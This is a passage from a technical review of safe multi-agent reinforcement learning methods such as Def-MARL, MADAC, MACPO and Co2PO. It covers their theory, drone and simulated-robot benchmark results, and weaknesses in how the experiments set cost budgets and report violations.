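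In the six particle tasks with three agents, 97.9% to 99.0% of agents stayed safe for a whole run. Each agent used its own $z_i$ without communicating, and sharing the largest value made little difference. A policy trained with eight agents kept 99.5% of agents safe in a team of 512 at the same density. That still leaves two or three unsafe agents per run on average, so the method did not reach its aim of zero violation.

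A safety margin helps compensate for critic errors. In one task, raising the margin from 0 to 0.5 increased the safety rate from 93.4% to 100%, while the task cost rose from 0.102 to 0.127.

The hardware tests used small Crazyflie drones. In one task, three drones had to pass through a narrow corridor and cover three goals. In the other, two drones had to keep a moving target in view without getting too close. The baselines used model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly plans ahead with a model of the drones. Each method ran from 16 starting positions per task.

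| Method | Corridor: successful runs | Inspection: steps with target out of view | Inspection: safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Def-MARL | 100% | 85.5 ± 42.9 | 100% |
| Centralised MPC | 0% | 206 ± 53.2 | 100% |
| Centralised MPC, goals assigned | 87.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Decentralised MPC | 62.5% | 251 ± 59.1 | 43.75% |

Decentralised MPC also had assigned goals in the corridor. Def-MARL also succeeded in all nine corridor runs with seven drones. These are good results for real robots, but 16 successes out of 16 are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 17% at 95% confidence. The tests included no other reinforcement learning method.

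Unlike an expected-cost surrogate, Def-MARL does not let safe runs offset unsafe ones, and it needs no Lagrange multiplier. However, the performance difference identity applies to sums of costs, not to the maximum that Def-MARL uses. Def-MARL therefore also lacks the trust-region bound on how much one update can increase the violation, which depends on that identity. Its theory also assumes deterministic dynamics without noise or communication delays.

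### MADAC: finding the states that agents can keep safe

A state can satisfy the constraint now and still make a later violation unavoidable. A car speeding towards a wall one metre away hasn't crashed yet, but no action can prevent the crash. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Li and Azizan, 2024) therefore looks for a controlled invariant set, a set of states in which the agents can remain forever without violating the constraint. Its algorithm is MADAC (multi-agent dual actor-critic).

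Let $g(s)$ be the safety margin in a state, negative when the state is unsafe. The safety value of a joint policy is

$$V_g(s) = \min_{t\ge0}\ \gamma_g^{\,t+1}\, g(s_t), \qquad 0<\gamma_g<1,$$

and the policy's invariant set contains the states where this is at least zero. Each agent has two policies. Its safety policy tries to raise the safety value, while its task policy seeks reward inside the invariant set and copies the safety policy outside it.

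The agents update their safety policies in turn, each picking the action with the highest safety value given the others' latest choices. With ten agents and five actions each, this means checking 50 options per state instead of 9.8 million joint actions. However, the resulting set of safe states may be too small. Suppose two robots are carrying a beam towards a pillar and must both turn the same way. If turning alone would make them drop the beam, neither robot can improve on going straight by changing only its own action, so the method classifies the state as unsafe.

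For the task policies, an agent may choose only actions that lead to a state in the invariant set, given the other agents' current actions. This check uses the joint action, so it includes the cross-agent effect that MACPO's surrogate omits.

Li and Azizan prove that the exact procedure converges to a generalised Nash equilibrium, a feasible joint policy $\boldsymbol\pi_*$ that no agent can improve by making a *feasible* change alone:

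$$J(\bar\pi^i, \boldsymbol\pi_*^{-i}) \le J(\boldsymbol\pi_*) \quad\text{for every } i \text{ and every } \bar\pi^i \text{ such that } (\bar\pi^i, \boldsymbol\pi_*^{-i}) \text{ is feasible}.$$

In a generalised Nash equilibrium, each agent's options depend on what the others do, rather than being fixed as in an ordinary Nash equilibrium. The earlier deadlock at $p = q = 0.5$ in the two-agent game is such an equilibrium, with half the best possible return.

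MADAC would escape that deadlock if the constraint were that agent 2 never acts riskily. Agent 2's safety policy is to be careful, so the state after entry belongs to the invariant set, and agent 1 may enter every time. Agent 2's task policy must then be careful too. Unlike an expected-cost surrogate, the separate safety policy gives agent 2 a reason to make room for agent 1 in advance.

The proof requires exact values and deterministic dynamics, and the definition of the safety value makes approximation difficult. Since $\gamma_g^{\,t+1}$ shrinks towards zero, no state can have a positive safety value when margins are bounded, and every permanently safe state has a value of exactly zero, however large its margin. With $\gamma_g = 0.99$, a violation of size 1 that happens 500 steps later gives a value of −0.0065, which a neural network's approximation error could easily hide. Li and Azizan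 note that their procedure also works with other discounted definitions, including a common one that adds $(1-\gamma_g)g(s)$ and so preserves information about the margin.

The practical algorithm also goes back to multipliers, one for each agent, because it can't list all the safe actions when actions are continuous. If a multiplier rises when the safety value is negative and falls when it is positive, accurate values could only push it up, as with a zero budget. Li and Azizan report that MADAC earned much higher rewards and had fewer violations than existing methods on safe multi-agent benchmarks, though it still had some violations.

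## What the experiments show about cost and reward

Most published tests of MACPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian and MAFOCOPS use a few simulated robot benchmarks. The original tests are several years old, but newer papers still use MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian as baselines, and those comparisons better show how the two algorithms perform today.

### The benchmarks

Gu and colleagues built two of the benchmarks by adding hazards to existing simulators. In Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, each agent controls some of the joints of one walking or running robot. A label such as 2x4 means two agents with four joints each. In Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite, the agents control the joints of one or two robot arms that lift, stack or insert objects. One version of the peg-in-hole task has 14 agents with one joint each. In Safe Multi-Agent Isaac Gym, which Zhao and colleagues also used, pairs of robot hands pass an object from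 one hand to the other or rotate two objects around each other.

The cost is 1 at every unsafe step and 0 otherwise. The definition of an unsafe step depends on the task, and the budgets differ widely between the two studies:

| Task | Unsafe step | Budget in Gu and colleagues (for MACPO) | Budget in Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a zigzag corridor | torso within 1.8 m of a wall, or robot toppled | 0.2 | 50 |
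| Many-segment ant in a corridor | same | 1 | 25 |
| Half-cheetah | torso within 9 m of a moving obstacle | 5 | 30 |
| Two-arm peg-in-hole | peg enters a marked area | 30 | not tested |
| Hand-over | one finger of the first hand moves too far | not tested | 15 |
| Reorientation with two hands | same | not tested | 110 |

(Zhao and colleagues raised the budget to 70 for the ant with eight agents and to 80 for a longer many-segment ant.)

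All the agents that control a robot incur the same cost at the same time, because the cost depends on the position of the torso or, in the lifting and stacking tasks, on the height of the gripper.

### The first results

Gu and colleagues compared their two algorithms, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, with IPPO, MAPPO and HAPPO, which ignore cost. They used five random seeds and plotted the results as curves. MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian started from unsafe policies, quickly reduced their costs to zero or nearly zero, and kept them there. The other three algorithms mostly exceeded the cost budgets.

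MACPO's cost fell more steadily, but MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward. It even earned more than MAPPO in the ant tasks, perhaps because an ant that avoids falling also walks farther, or because MAPPO-Lagrangian updates its agents one after another. Neither algorithm earned more than HAPPO in any task.

The budgets limit what these results can show. A budget of 0.2 allows about one unsafe step in every five episodes, so the ant tasks test whether agents can learn to avoid a hazard almost completely, not whether the surrogate can hold a cost well above zero. In the peg-in-hole task, the costs ended near zero although the budget was 30, so the budget wasn't restricting the agents by then.

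### MAFOCOPS against the earlier methods

Zhao and colleagues set looser budgets. In the MuJoCo tasks, the budget was half the cost that standard algorithms reached after a million samples. For the robot hands, it was a quarter of the cost that standard algorithms reached after a tenth of the training. Each algorithm trained on 10 million samples per MuJoCo task, with five seeds.

All three constrained algorithms met the budgets in the MuJoCo tasks. MAFOCOPS had the best overall reward, although its advantage in the half-cheetah tasks was mainly faster learning. MACPO's reward dropped when six agents controlled the many-segment ant, and MAFOCOPS did better there. In the hand tasks, MAPPO-Lagrangian took a long time to reduce its cost. During reorientation, its cost then dropped suddenly, and its reward fell too.

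MAFOCOPS was also between 9% and 58% faster than MACPO. With the ant, the difference in speed was largest for eight agents:

| Agents controlling the ant | MACPO, steps per second | MAFOCOPS, steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 218 | 270 |
| 4 | 130 | 160 |
| 8 | 73 | 115 |

The memory savings were small, at most 13 MiB, and in two of the 13 setups MAFOCOPS used slightly more memory than MACPO.

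MAFOCOPS normally caps its Lagrange multiplier at 1.3. Zhao and colleagues report that removing the cap lowers the reward by an average of 6.7% across four tasks, with results ranging from a 1% gain in one many-segment ant task to a 12% loss in a half-cheetah task. The next table gives the reward and cost for each cap as a fraction of HAPPO's, averaged over the same four tasks.

| Cap on the multiplier | Reward | Cost |
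|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 | 0.125 |
| 1.3 | 0.845 | 0.099 |
| 2 | 0.852 | 0.151 |
| 3 | 0.821 | 0.085 |
| 5 | 0.803 | 0.149 |
| none | 0.792 | 0.126 |

Reward mostly falls as the cap rises, possibly because an uncapped multiplier keeps growing during a long violation and continues to penalize cost after the agents are back within budget. The costs show no such trend, so their variation may be largely due to chance. Removing the cap also raised the cost by about a quarter, which the 6.7% figure doesn't reflect. But the capped algorithm can't enforce the budget if the multiplier must exceed 1.3 to outweigh the reward for unsafe behaviour.

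### How the methods fare in newer tests

Patel and Truong used MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian as baselines for Co2PO in February 2026. They took the tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used safety benchmark, and the baseline algorithms from its companion library, SafePO. Each method trained for 3 million steps with three seeds and a budget of 25. The first four tasks reward robots for running but limit their speed. Each cell gives the final reward, then the final cost:

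| Method | Half-cheetah, 2 agents | Half-cheetah, 6 agents | Ant, 2 agents | Ant, 4 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 3,068 / 667 | 3,381 / 806 | 1,386 / 286 | 1,486 / 342 |
| HAPPO | 2,878 / 532 | 3,249 / 740 | 2,041 / 428 | 1,966 / 445 |
| MACPO | 657 / 0.5 | 1,159 / 25.3 | 378 / 0.5 | 459 / 1.5 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 1,882 / 1.1 | 1,754 / 2.2 | 1,038 / 1.4 | 1,253 / 1.5 |
| Co2PO | 2,018 / 15.2 | 1,829 / 8.9 | 1,330 / 13.8 | 1,308 / 11.3 |

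MAPPO-Lagrangian still earned 1.5 to 2.9 times as much reward as MACPO. Its cost stayed far below the budget, averaging no more than 4 even at its worst checkpoint. MACPO's cost was also low, except with six agents, where it ended almost exactly at the budget.

MACPO's low reward probably has little to do with the budget, since it left almost all of the budget unused in three of the four tasks. In three tasks, even MAPPO and HAPPO had policies at some point in training that met the budget and earned more than any MACPO policy that met it. The simplest explanation is that MACPO learns slowly. A fifth task supports this, because no method incurred any cost there and MACPO still earned only 0.14, compared with 2.4 for MAPPO and 6.1 for MAPPO-Lagrangian.

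That fifth task is the easiest of three in which agents navigate a shared space to reach goals. In the two harder versions, every method failed to meet the budget of 25:

| Method | Level 1, reward / cost | Level 2, reward / cost |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 1.7 / 78 | 1.6 / 83 |
| HAPPO | 8.8 / 47 | 3.7 / 87 |
| MACPO | −0.1 / 76 | −0.1 / 59 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 1.9 / 56 | 1.2 / 76 |
| Co2PO | 2.6 / 79 | 1.1 / 71 |

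At level 1, HAPPO had both the highest reward and the lowest average cost, although it does not account for cost. Longer training might change these results, but so far the constrained methods' success on a single running robot has not carried over to these tasks. MAPPO-Lagrangian and MACPO also did poorly in SafeDiSTL's transport task, where three separate robots push a package, and in Def-MARL's tests MAPPO-Lagrangian was either unsafe or inefficient.

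### Do multipliers suppress exploration?

Patel and Truong argue that multiplier methods react only after a violation and then penalize cost so broadly that agents stop exploring. Co2PO adds communication to such a method. Each agent predicts whether it will incur a cost within the next few steps. If the predicted risk is high enough, the agent posts a message to a shared blackboard, giving a summary of its state, its intentions and whether it will yield. Other agents can read up to three messages before acting. A small penalty on posting and an adjustable risk threshold keep the messages rare.

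In the running tasks, Co2PO's best policy within the budget scored about 7% higher than MAPPO-Lagrangian's. This gain probably comes from the agents' communication through the blackboard. The full method scored 2,054 on the two-agent half-cheetah and 1,468 on the four-agent ant. Without the blackboard, it scored 1,907 and 1,365, almost the same as MAPPO-Lagrangian's 1,904 and 1,374. However, these differences are only about two standard deviations across three seeds.

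The evidence about exploration is weaker. During the first million steps, Co2PO averaged a reward of 1,221 and MAPPO-Lagrangian 881, but MAPPO, which has no cost penalty, averaged only 1,023. The penalty therefore can't explain the whole gap. Another likely cause is the learning rate of the policy networks, which was more than five times as high for Co2PO as for MAPPO, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian. HAPPO, which also learned quickly, had the same rate as Co2PO.

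MAPPO-Lagrangian used less than a tenth of its budget, but its multiplier could barely adjust. The multiplier started at 0.78, with a step size of 0.00001. With the published update rule and about 20 updates per batch of data, unused budget would have lowered it by only about 0.04 over all of training. The baseline therefore applied a nearly fixed penalty, and a multiplier that could fall faster might have let the agents use more of the budget.

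Fixed penalties like this seem common in these comparisons. Zhao and colleagues used multiplier step sizes below a millionth in the hand tasks and found that MAPPO-Lagrangian's performance depended heavily on its initial multiplier. They chose a different initial value for each type of robot but kept the same settings for MACPO and MAFOCOPS throughout each benchmark.

Co2PO's extra reward also came with more violations. At its worst checkpoints, its average cost was five to six times the budget, and over the course of training, 29% to 45% of its evaluation episodes exceeded the budget. Patel and Truong describe these violations as confined to early training, but their results table shows that Co2PO took between 1.6 and 2.8 million of the 3 million steps to become feasible. These violations may be acceptable in a simulator, but they would rule out training on a robot that could injure someone.

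### Budgets under disturbances

Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens to trained policies when some agents receive slightly wrong observations. Their results are also a useful comparison of the algorithms, because they weren't proposing a rival training method. In the reorientation task with six agents, they obtained:

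| Method | Reward | Cost | Reward with random errors | Cost with random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 526 | 66 | 497 | 129 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 619 | 0 | 597 | 0 |
| HASAC-Lag | 543 | 27 | 502 | 47 |
| WCMASAC | 633 | 7 | 610 | 8 |

The errors affected three of the six agents. HASAC-Lag and WCMASAC are newer algorithms that can reuse data from earlier policies. MAPPO-Lagrangian came close to the best reward and had no cost. MACPO had the lowest reward and the highest cost.

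Random errors almost doubled MACPO's cost but lowered its reward by only about 5%, so someone who monitored only the reward could easily miss the problem. With the budget of 110 that Zhao and colleagues used for this task, MACPO's cost would have gone from well under the limit to over it. Errors chosen to do harm raised the cost of every method, including MAPPO-Lagrangian, to about 21.

The surrogate does not protect against faulty sensors. A wrong observation can change an agent's behaviour without any update to its policy, so neither the predicted cost nor the trust region limits the effect. A policy that must cope with such faults needs to keep its cost some margin below the budget or be trained with the faults included.

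### Violations that the reports can hide

MACPO's theorem guarantees that costs stay within budget after every update, so a good test has to report costs throughout training for every run. Published summaries often leave out the violations that matter most. For example, Zhao and colleagues plot the median of five seeds and shade the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile. That range normally runs from the second-lowest value to the second-highest, so one run could exceed its budget by any amount throughout training without changing the plot.

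Patel and Truong do report peak costs and violation rates, which is more informative. But they evaluate agents with deterministic actions, while the surrogate predicts the cost of the stochastic policies that agents use during training. A robot that never exceeds the speed limit when it takes its preferred action might still exceed it while exploring. Their main measure, feasible return, also uses only the best checkpoint that met the budget, so it ignores any violations before or after that point.

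Patel and Truong also define the constraint on discounted cost but measure undiscounted totals. With their discount factor of 0.96, a cost of 1 at every step forever adds up to 25, which equals the budget. A robot that is unsafe at every step would therefore satisfy the constraint, even though its measured cost over 1,000 steps would be 1,000. For MACPO, they list a separate cost discount of 0.09. If this isn't a misprint, a cost two steps later has a weight below 0.01, and MACPO's surrogate gives almost no weight to an action's later consequences.

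Choosing a cost budget can be difficult. A fixed number such as 25 may be strict for one robot and loose for another, and a budget set as a fraction of an unconstrained algorithm's cost has no direct connection to what is safe. *Safe Multiagent Learning With Soft Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) presents a framework that does not require manual tuning of the safety bounds and tests it in simulation and on real robots.

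### Would the tests reveal the cross-agent term?

The single-robot tasks can't reproduce the counterexample to MACPO's lemma, because every agent incurs the same cost. In the hand tasks, the cost depends on a single finger, so the agent that controls that finger can largely determine the cost alone. Good results in these tasks are therefore weak evidence that the missing cross-agent term is harmless.

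Experiments with a shared cost could still reveal the other problem described earlier, in which several agents each use up the same slack. This problem appears only when the cost is close to the budget. The closest test is the six-agent half-cheetah in Patel and Truong's study, where the budget was 25 and MACPO's average cost did not exceed 27 at any checkpoint. It is encouraging that the agents did not overshoot by much, but this is one task with three seeds, and in the other running tasks MACPO stayed too far below the budget to show whether the problem occurs.

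The results on the harder navigation tasks are also inconclusive. MACPO failed these tasks, but so did algorithms with no cost constraint and an algorithm whose agents communicate. Slow learning or the difficulty of the tasks may therefore explain the failures.

A better experiment would give each agent its own cost and compare the surrogate's prediction with the measured cost after every update. A simulation of the two-agent game could use two vehicles at a crossing, with a budget for only one. Running both the per-agent and corrected surrogates on the same data with the same KL limit would show how much of the overshoot comes from the missing term. The experiment should also vary the number of agents and start with the cost close to the budget, where the two surrogates should differ most in the updates they allow.
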